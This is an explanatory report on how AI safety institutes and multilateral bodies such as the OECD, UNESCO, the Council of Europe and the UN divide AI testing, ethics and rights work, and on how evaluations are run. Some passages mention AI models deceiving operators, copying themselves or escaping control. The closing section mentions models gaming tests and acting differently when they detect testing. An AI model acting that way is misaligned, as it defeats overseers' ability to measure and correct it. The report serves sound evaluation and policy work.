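# The division of labour between AI safety institutes and multilateral ethics and rights bodies

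## The institutes, the multilateral bodies and their mandates

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Several intergovernmental organisations had begun working on AI years earlier, as a matter of ethics, human rights and public policy. The main ones are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which 38 mostly wealthy states compare and coordinate their policies; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU; and the United Nations itself.

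Roughly, the institutes test models, while the multilateral bodies write principles, recommendations and treaties on how states and companies should develop and use AI. No treaty or agreement sets out this division, so it has to be inferred from the organisations' mandates (the tasks and powers that governments have formally given them), official statements and work.

The OECD is a policy forum whose AI Principles include human rights, so it fits poorly into a division between "safety bodies" and "rights bodies". The second label suits the Council of Europe much better. When a UN advisory body on AI asked for comments on its interim report in early 2024, the OECD (2024) credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in several fields, including the promotion and protection of international human rights law. It described its own primary function as that of "a forum for expert analysis and sharing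 of best practice", working with business. The submission was partly diplomacy, since the OECD was proposing a role for itself beside the UN and had reason to be generous, but the rest of the document supports that description. The OECD offered the UN a database of AI policies from 70 jurisdictions, an expert group that scans for cross-border risks, a framework for classifying AI systems and a definition of "AI system" for lawmakers to use.

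### From Bletchley to the Network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

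Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU attended the summit. Their joint text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), treated two sets of problems differently. On human rights, fairness, transparency, privacy, bias and accountability, the signatories welcomed the work already under way in "existing fora". They treated "frontier" AI separately, defining it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. They worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and for these risks they set a new agenda of shared scientific research, evaluation metrics, testing tools and expertise inside government.

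The Declaration is the closest thing the division of labour has to a founding text, but it does not assign tasks. Its signatories included "safety" among the issues they welcomed existing forums addressing, and they resolved to work on frontier risk through those forums as well as through future summits. A government that wanted the OECD or the UN to take on frontier risk could cite the Declaration in support.

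The summit narrowed again on its last day, when a smaller group of countries and companies met to discuss testing. Ten countries, the EU and leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, but China did not. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that developers and governments should have frontier models tested for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and "significant societal harms", a wider remit than weapons and hacking. The UK launched its institute as its contribution, and the first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

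An evaluation here is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes, or ask it for help with a dangerous biological procedure and have experts grade the answers. Araujo and colleagues describe such tests as central to the first institutes' work.

The UK then made bilateral agreements with the US, to develop suites of evaluations together and run a joint test on a publicly accessible model, and with Canada, to share computing resources for safety research. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The signatories were the same governments that had attended the testing session at Bletchley. They declared a "shared ambition"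 to build an international network and listed possible forms of cooperation, such as exchanging evaluations and data sets, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. The Seoul text does not mention human rights, which appear several times in the Bletchley Declaration.

In September 2024, the US secretaries of commerce and state announced a list of members that added Kenya and left out Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Germany and Italy are still linked indirectly through the EU. The ten members are the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya.

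These ten launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, described its institutes and offices as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". This is the members' description of themselves, and it does not define how their work differs from that of the OECD or UNESCO, or assign tasks to other bodies. The Network's first products were also technical. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency that housed the American institute, lists the findings of a first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced systems, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound). The day before the launch,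 the think tank New America published *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024), which argued for multidisciplinary dialogues to complement the Network.

The Network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name. In a press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, UK ministers presented the Network's new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. The UK became Network Coordinator, and the membership stayed the same.

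In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, beside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first joint best-practice guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes its contents:

- how to define what an evaluation is for, and how to choose benchmarks (standard test sets) that fit the purpose;
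- how to make results comparable, from the settings under which a model produces answers to the criteria for scoring them;
- how to improve elicitation step by step, elicitation being the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and settings, to bring out a model's full ability;
- how to run the tests, keep logs and find errors.

The guidance covers how to measure well and is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models from outside the companies that build them. The members' next topic is the capabilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

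### What the institutes may do

Araujo and colleagues studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave, and found that they share three features. All are technical government institutions. Each has a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for its country's AI policy. None has regulatory powers, so they can test a model and publish guidance but cannot order a company to change the model or keep it off the market. They work through research, standards and cooperation with industry and other governments.

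The institutes' funding and staffing differed from the start. At the time of the study, in October 2024, the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Membership of the Network is therefore not a measure of how much testing a country can do.

An institute without regulatory powers depends on developers for access to their models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 expert post on the OECD's website that does not represent the OECD's official view, notes that companies have voluntarily committed to provide access through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs. Thorough evaluation may need more than this "black-box" access, such as "white-box" access to the model's internal workings. It also matters whether the tester receives the model before or after the developer has tuned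 its behaviour, because tuning can hide abilities the underlying model still has.

The EU AI Office, the European Union's member of the Network, is an exception to most of this. It is part of the European Commission, runs evaluations and has a unit for AI safety, but its primary job is to regulate under the EU's AI Act. It can request information from the companies that provide models and impose sanctions on them. Of the ten members that write joint guidance, it is the only one that also has a law to enforce. The expert post lists this difference among the obstacles to cooperation, since one office has legal guarantees of access while others rely on goodwill, and a body with a national security focus may be unable to share what it learns.

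### What the multilateral bodies have made

The OECD's instrument is the oldest of the group. Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually called the OECD AI Principles, on 22 May 2019, after an expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, academia and civil society had worked on it over four meetings. The OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 countries drew their own principles from it a month later. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover:

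1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
2. the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
3. transparency and explainability;
4. robustness, security and safety;
5. accountability.

The OECD's recommendations to governments cover research investment, the wider digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international cooperation. The text addresses both rights and innovation, a balance that matches what the OECD told the UN in 2024. Its preamble refers to preserving economic incentives to innovate and to trustworthiness as a competitive advantage.

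The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Principles apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In May 2024 it added material on misinformation, misuse and safety, including a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. So a body on the "ethics and policy" side wrote safety into its standards in 2019 and strengthened the passage five years later. The Principles remain general, though. Under them, developers' systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but the OECD leaves it to others to work out how to measure that.

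The Principles are soft law, so states that endorse them have no legal duty to follow them. A government that ignored them would face some embarrassment before its peers but no penalty. The OECD says its recommendations express a political commitment, and it expects adherents, which can include non-members, to do their best to carry them out. It supports the Principles with practical guidance, a public database of national policies and periodic reports on how governments apply them.

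UNESCO's ethics recommendation is just as non-binding but reached far more countries. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021) reported that all 193 member states, including China and the UK, adopted it unanimously in November 2021. The United States, then home to most of the leading AI developers, was not a UNESCO member at the time, so it had no vote on the world's most widely adopted text on AI ethics. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records delegates from 102 member states at the negotiations in spring 2021, with the US present only as an observer.

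UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in 2021, asks member states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation where they need it. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to disposal, and its eleven areas for policy action include gender, culture, education, health, work and the environment. The first area is ethical impact assessment, a structured inquiry into how an AI system, in a given use, affects people and their rights. The Recommendation does not give a single definition of AI, because technical change would make it outdated. It is also limited to ethical questions "within UNESCO's mandate", which centres on education, science, culture and communication.

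The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Its purpose is to make the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join, and the 21 signatories by June 2026 included the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Signing alone does not bind a state to the whole treaty, and by that date only the EU had ratified it.

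The Convention applies differently to public authorities and private companies, which Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, relates to the setting in which states negotiated it. Each party must apply the treaty to its own public authorities. For other private actors, it can either apply the same obligations or address the risks through other suitable measures. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* show what parties have chosen. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take other measures. AI developers in different signatory states may therefore face different duties.

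The most recent bodies are the two that the United Nations General Assembly created by one resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting place for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The United Nations says the Dialogue gives every country "a seat at the table of AI" for the first time. It scheduled the first session for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and the second for New York in May 2027.

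The proposed themes for the UN Dialogue span both sides of this division of labour. One group of topics covers safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the compatibility of national approaches. Another covers human rights, transparency and human oversight. Others cover economic and cultural effects and the gap between countries that have computing power and skills and countries that lack them. Participants can exchange experience and air disagreements, but the Dialogue has no testing staff and makes no binding decisions.

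### The bodies compared

| Body | Members | Legal force | Main product | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network and its institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None for the Network's joint texts | Evaluations, joint tests, guidance on testing | Some institutes, mostly by voluntary agreement with developers | None, except for the EU AI Office |
| OECD | 38 states; others may adhere to the Principles | Soft law: a political commitment | AI Principles, policy database and analysis | None | None |
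| UNESCO | 193 states at adoption | Soft law: voluntary application | Recommendation on the ethics of AI, with ethical impact assessment | None | None |
| Council of Europe | 46 states; 21 signatories to the Convention, some from outside Europe | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | Framework Convention | None | None over developers directly; parties must act through their own law |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | None | Yearly scientific report; meetings on governance | None | None |

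The membership column shows that the work is divided mostly within governments. Seven of the Network's ten members belong to the OECD and the EU takes part in its work, so only Kenya and Singapore are outside it. Five of the ten (Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US) have signed the Convention. The same state may send engineers to one meeting and diplomats or lawyers to another, and whether the two groups talk depends on domestic arrangements. Most countries, however, are outside the Network. Brazil, China, India and Nigeria, for example, all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and have a seat in the UN Dialogue, but they don't belong to the Network and so have no say in its joint methods for testing frontier models.

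The multilateral bodies have a channel among themselves. In its 2024 submission, the OECD pointed to GlobalPolicy.ai, a platform it shares with the Council of Europe, UNESCO, the UN, the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Commission and the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. No national safety institute is on that list. The Commission is the only organisation that belongs to both the platform and the Network, which it joins through its AI Office. The AI Office is also the only body in the table that can both test a model and penalise the company behind it.

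## Safety, security, ethics and rights as dividing words

AI safety institutes test models, while multilateral ethics and rights bodies write principles and treaties. The EU AI Office is an exception. Officials usually explain this division with the words safety, security, ethics and rights. None of these words has one agreed meaning in AI policy, and their meanings overlap, so when a government chooses a word for a risk, it is often also choosing who will work on it.

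### What the words mean

"Safety" has a broad sense and a narrow one. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's briefing for the Bletchley summit, acknowledges that AI safety has no universally agreed definition and suggests that it means preventing AI from doing harm and limiting whatever harm it does. The damage could be physical, psychological or economic, could fall on one person or the whole world, and need not be intended. In this broad sense, a chatbot that gives biased advice and a model that helps somebody make a weapon are both safety problems.

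In the narrow sense, safety covers only severe risks from the most advanced models. The British officials also used this sense in the same briefing, when they said the summit would concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. CSIS followed the American institute in limiting "AI safety" to advanced systems, and warned that people who use the term disagree about whether it includes ethics and bias.

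The British officials defined safety broadly but limited the summit's scope, and they left the remaining harms to other bodies. They listed misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, and wrote that these were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own arrangements. The bodies they named as already at work included the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative) and the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries drew up guidance for AI developers. They said they wanted to avoid duplicating this work, not to minimise the harms. This states the division of labour more plainly than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, although it committed only the UK.

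"Security" concerns hostile actors and the state, so an accident with no adversary behind it can be a safety failure but is not ordinarily a security one. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the UK government published when it set up the institute, defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage, steal or leak them. Ministers now more often mean protecting the country from attackers who use AI. Both meanings involve defence ministries, police and intelligence agencies, which are habitually secretive. Chinese, an official language of the UN, commonly uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a distinction that matters a good deal in London can disappear in a UN text.

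"Ethics" concerns what people ought to do, whether or not a law requires it. Lawful conduct can therefore be unethical, and nobody can sue over an ethical principle alone. Ethics also covers questions in which no identifiable person has been harmed, such as how countries should share the gains from AI or how much energy a model should use. That is why UNESCO's recommendation can cover subjects from gender to the environment. Settling such questions takes argument and agreement, which forums of governments and experts can provide.

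"Rights" here means legal claims that a person can hold against a state. Under human rights law, the state must respect these rights and often must also protect people from violations by others, including companies. A person who believes that a member of the Council of Europe has failed in either duty can go to the national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights. Legislators, regulators and judges are therefore responsible for upholding rights. Human rights law usually affects companies indirectly, through the domestic laws that states pass to meet their own obligations.

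Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loans, and the model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than applicants from other groups with the same finances. This is a safety problem in the broad sense, because people suffer economic harm, but not in the narrow sense, since the model need not be advanced. It becomes a security problem only if, say, an attacker has tampered with the training data. It is an ethical problem even where the law permits it, and a rights problem if the state has failed to protect the applicants from discrimination. Because the case can be described in several ways, an official could choose a label that justifies passing it to another department.

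### The British institute from 2023 to 2025

The UK's institute began with a wider scope than the summit at which ministers launched it. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that the institute would test frontier models before and after release and explore all the risks, including social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* later reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had described these risks as ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

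The founding paper turned this into four areas for early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both legitimate and harmful uses, for example in chemistry, biology, hacking or persuasion;
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, biased outputs and reasoning, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination;
- the safety and security of systems, chiefly how well their safeguards stand up to attack;
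- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The UK government paper repeated the broad definition of safety from the summit briefing and added "social" to the kinds of harm it covered. It suggested that the institute could develop techniques for finding bias in training data. The institute's societal evaluations were to build on the work of other British organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. In October 2023 the government had argued that bias was best addressed in other processes, but in early November it listed bias among the institute's own possible tasks. The two positions are compatible if the first applies to a two-day summit and the second to a permanent body with researchers, but they show that the word "safety" had not settled whether bias was included.

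A Labour government took office in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to risks "with security implications": chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry). It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI.

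Kyle gave a further reason in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's staff were scientists studying the most serious emerging risks, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said. Kyle was proposing to divide the work by the kind of judgement it calls for, with scientists handling measurement and elected politicians handling disputed values.

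Ten days later, in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He explained that his department was dealing with those matters through initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He did not say whether anyone in those programmes would test frontier models for bias.

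He also left out every multilateral body. In 2023, officials had pointed to the OECD and the Council of Europe as places where work on the wider harms was going on. In 2025, the minister pointed to two programmes in his own department, which also housed the institute. His letter therefore distinguished between the work of teams in a single British ministry, and we can infer little from it about what the UK expected of multilateral bodies. In the week of the Munich speech, the UK had also joined the US in refusing to sign the joint statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The government said this was partly because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

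On the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) used softer wording in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*. He told members that the staff's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias", and that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. The difference from the letter is small, but it matters for what the institute may do. The founding paper had given the institute the job of investigating biased outputs, not the political task of deciding what counts as bias. An evaluator can repeatedly send a model the same job application under a male and a female name and report how often the answers differ. Somebody else can then decide which differences are unacceptable. The two tasks are not fully separate, because the evaluator has to choose which groups and outcomes to compare, but tests for dangerous knowledge of chemistry also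 require choices about what to measure. Kyle's argument is a good reason to keep scientists from ruling on bias, but a weaker reason to keep them from measuring it.

"Security" also fit what remained awkwardly. Kyle told the Munich audience that the staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. In the letter he cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks from the models themselves. A model could escape its operators without any hostile human being involved, so this is a safety risk in the narrow sense, although the UK now classes it as security. The press release had not mentioned this risk, and the change misled at least one reporter. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote for Fortune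 that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI "running amok".

The change of word seems to have affected who sees the results. Under the founding paper, the institute was to share findings, where appropriate, with regulators, companies, international partners and the public. At Munich, Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said the government would share these results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. UNESCO, which has nearly every state as a member, is not an ally in that sense. Its staff will have to rely on what the institute chooses to publish to learn whether a given model is dangerous.

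### The objections and the government's reply

The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose work the founding paper had proposed to build on, objected at once. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the scope of its own institute. He argued that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed, including some that the government had previously committed to tackling through its institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought that inaction could turn the public against AI.

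Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, made a different complaint, calling the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, he thought security and transparency reinforced each other. He warned that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would hand those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. His concern was close to the founding paper's suggestion that the institute might build tools to examine training data.

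The government replied that nothing of substance had changed. Kyle said in the UK government press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. A spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". The spokesperson added that the government remained committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and innovation in the market.

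The second-to-last claim is hard to reconcile with the record. The founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities". Meyer found that the institute had also studied how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. On a charitable reading, the paper described only what early evaluations would "likely" cover, and a body can list four areas while putting most of its effort into two or three. Even so, the government cannot easily claim both that the work would stay the same and that bias was no longer a focus, unless nobody had been working on bias. Birtwistle's complaint was sound with respect to the mandate, but how much the public lost in practice depends on how much testing for bias the institute would otherwise have done and on whether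 others took it up.

The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's current page, *AI Security Institute*, describes the institute's mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This description contains neither "safety" nor "security", and it doesn't specify whether the risks include bias.

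### The American institute and the Network

The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, four months after the British one, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He objected to this use of the word "security" but organised much of the centre's work around another. The same announcement gave the centre the job of testing models for risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

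The institute's tasks also changed. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government and to draw up voluntary agreements with developers. It would assess foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities and track the state of international competition. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help to ensure US dominance of international AI standards. None of the listed tasks concerned bias, privacy or rights. The earlier institute had not been a rights body either, but according to CSIS, its consortium of more than 200 organisations was expected to work on guidance covering privacy-preserving machine learning and how people make sense of AI.

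The American centre has the task of resisting foreign regulation, but it shares the Network with the EU AI Office, which enforces the sort of law that American officials might call burdensome. This affects the division of labour because two members can agree on how to score a test and still disagree about what should follow from the score.

In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, an opinion piece which the Harvard Kennedy School excerpted, Paulo Carvao (2025) read the American renaming as a choice between two visions, one of long-term risk mitigation and public accountability and the other of innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The institute's tasks on competition and standards support his reading. However, it still tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, which suggests that he overstates the break, at least on severe misuse.

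A second American renaming, unlike the first, left the institute's mandate unchanged. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to federal agencies' official communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

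The centre's practice also changed in ways that neither name suggests. The Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared political influence over the findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. For anyone outside the US government who hoped to use the centre's evaluations, the halt in publication probably matters more than either change of name.

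The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. According to the UK government, its renewed focus on measurement reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. These reasons explain the addition of "measurement" and "evaluation" better than the removal of "safety", which the news service MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The Network may have removed the word because the British and American members had already dropped it from their own names, and keeping it in the joint one would have been odd, but this is an inference and the members did not give it as a reason.

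American officials have since applied the new vocabulary to earlier events. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

"Measurement" differs from the four dividing words because it describes a method without specifying a harm. Researchers can measure bias as well as hacking ability. The Network's new name therefore excludes less than "security" does, and its members could take up discrimination or privacy without changing it again. Whether they do depends on their priorities and, for the American and British members, on what ministers have told them to do.

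### Safety and ethics in the research literature

Ministers might defend the division by saying that safety and ethics are separate fields with separate experts. Two studies from 2025 give conflicting evidence on this.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research on AI safety to test the common impression that the field is about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They found a large body of work on practical problems with current systems, including adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail) and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). They argue for a plural conception of the field because, in their view, the narrow one puts off researchers who care about other harms, misleads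 the public, and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. Their choice of literature probably helps their case somewhat, since a good deal of the work on extreme risks appears in preprints, company reports and online forums, which a review of mostly peer-reviewed research will tend to miss.

For *Mind the Gap* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorships among 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them. When the researchers removed a small number of the contributors who linked the two communities from the network, the separation became much sharper.

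The 80% is less striking if the two groups differ greatly in size. If three quarters of the authors worked on safety and everyone chose partners at random, 62.5% of pairs would still fall within one group (0.75² + 0.25²). The concentration of the bridges matters more, because contact between the fields relies on a few people who may change jobs or lose interest. The sample covers technical conferences, so it largely leaves out the lawyers and philosophers who staff and advise the multilateral bodies. Including them would probably widen the gap.

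The two findings are compatible. Safety research is broad and overlaps with ethics, but researchers in the two fields mostly stay within their own communities. A government that divides its institutions along the same line is following a real social boundary among experts, which makes hiring and management easier. However, it can't claim that the problems divide the same way.

### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

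Some harms fall under all four words. In his Munich speech, Kyle said that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse material online, had seen reports of AI-generated material quadruple within a year. Making or possessing such images is a crime in the UK. When a general-purpose model produces one, its safeguards have failed, which is a safety problem in the broad sense. The image also violates children's rights, most plainly when the offender has altered a photograph of a real child, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges states to protect children from sexual exploitation. People disagree about related ethical questions, such as whether a developer should publish a powerful image model that anyone can modify, though nobody seriously disputes that the material itself is wrong.

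The British government classed this as a security risk and gave research on it to the institute's criminal misuse team and the Home Office. That label is a stretch, because the offenders are hostile to children, not to the state, and few of the images involve weapons or espionage. The material doesn't fit the narrow sense of safety especially well either, because an offender can make it with an image generator far from the frontier. Going by the labels alone, a government could just as well have given the problem to the police, a regulator or a children's rights body.

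Kyle's remark about politicians suggests why this harm went to the institute when bias did not, even though both can injure individual people through what a model produces and both can violate their rights. Parliament has already defined illegal images of children, and there is hardly any political dispute about the definition, so a scientist can test a model's safeguards without seeming to take sides. Parties and governments openly disagree about bias. But this difference is one of degree, because British law defines discrimination too. The Equality Act 2010 lists protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability, and an evaluator could test a model against that list without inventing a standard.

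No single body has all the means to deal with the images. The institute can test how easily users get round a model's safeguards, but it cannot order the developer to repair them. Parliament can make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images, as the government proposed in February 2025, and the police can then investigate the owners. The Internet Watch Foundation can find images and report them. A court or a UN committee can ask whether the state did enough to protect a child, which cannot be determined by testing a model. Each body could describe its part as safety, security or the protection of rights, but the others could not work out from that description what was left for them to do.

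## Testing a model and assessing its effect on people

The division of labour between the institutes and the multilateral bodies is clearer from their methods than from how they describe their work, since they can all say that they protect people from harmful AI. An evaluator starts with a model, while an impact assessment team starts with a planned use of an AI system.

### How an evaluation works

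The Network (NAAIMES) set out the procedure in its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers without a person judging each one. Most of these tests measure capability, meaning how well a model performs a given task.

An evaluator begins by stating the purpose of the test. The purpose might be to compare two models or to estimate how much a model could help a hacker, and these may call for different tasks. The evaluator then defines the "construct", the specific ability that the test should measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. This definition limits what anyone can conclude from the score. If a model does well on multiple-choice chemistry questions, we know that it can pick correct answers, but not whether it could guide somebody through a laboratory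 procedure.

Most evaluators then look for an existing benchmark. They should read some of its questions and check how hard they are, because a benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models if they all score close to 100%, a problem known as saturation. They also have to consider contamination, since a model trained on the questions may be reproducing memorized answers. A human baseline helps too, because a score of 10% could be poor or excellent depending on how well people do.

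The next step is elicitation. The evaluator may reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer before it answers, or change the format of the reply. An evaluator who does too little of this will underestimate the model. One who keeps adjusting the prompt to suit the same questions will get a score that doesn't hold up on new ones. NAAIMES describes this as among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap:

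- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for adjusting prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator leaves alone until the tuning is over and then uses for the reported score.

These percentages are only a starting point, and an evaluator with a very large benchmark could tune on a much smaller share of it.

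How testers should elicit a model's abilities depends on the purpose of the test. Someone investigating weapons risks wants to know the most a model can do and may test it with its safeguards switched off, while a test of a customer service tool should stay close to the prompts and settings that customers will encounter.

Evaluators should score every model by the same rules, even where the prompts differ. The choice of rule affects what the score means. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in five, an average success rate of 20%. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any succeeds (pass@10), the expected rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% to a user who relies on a single answer. When a language model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its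 judgements.

Finally, the evaluator reports the score with a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and keeps full logs of what the model received and produced. The evaluator reads the logs because models sometimes get high scores by exploiting a fault in the test or searching for the answers online. Some models also behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested. A model may detect these signs without mentioning them, and researchers don't yet know how to measure this.

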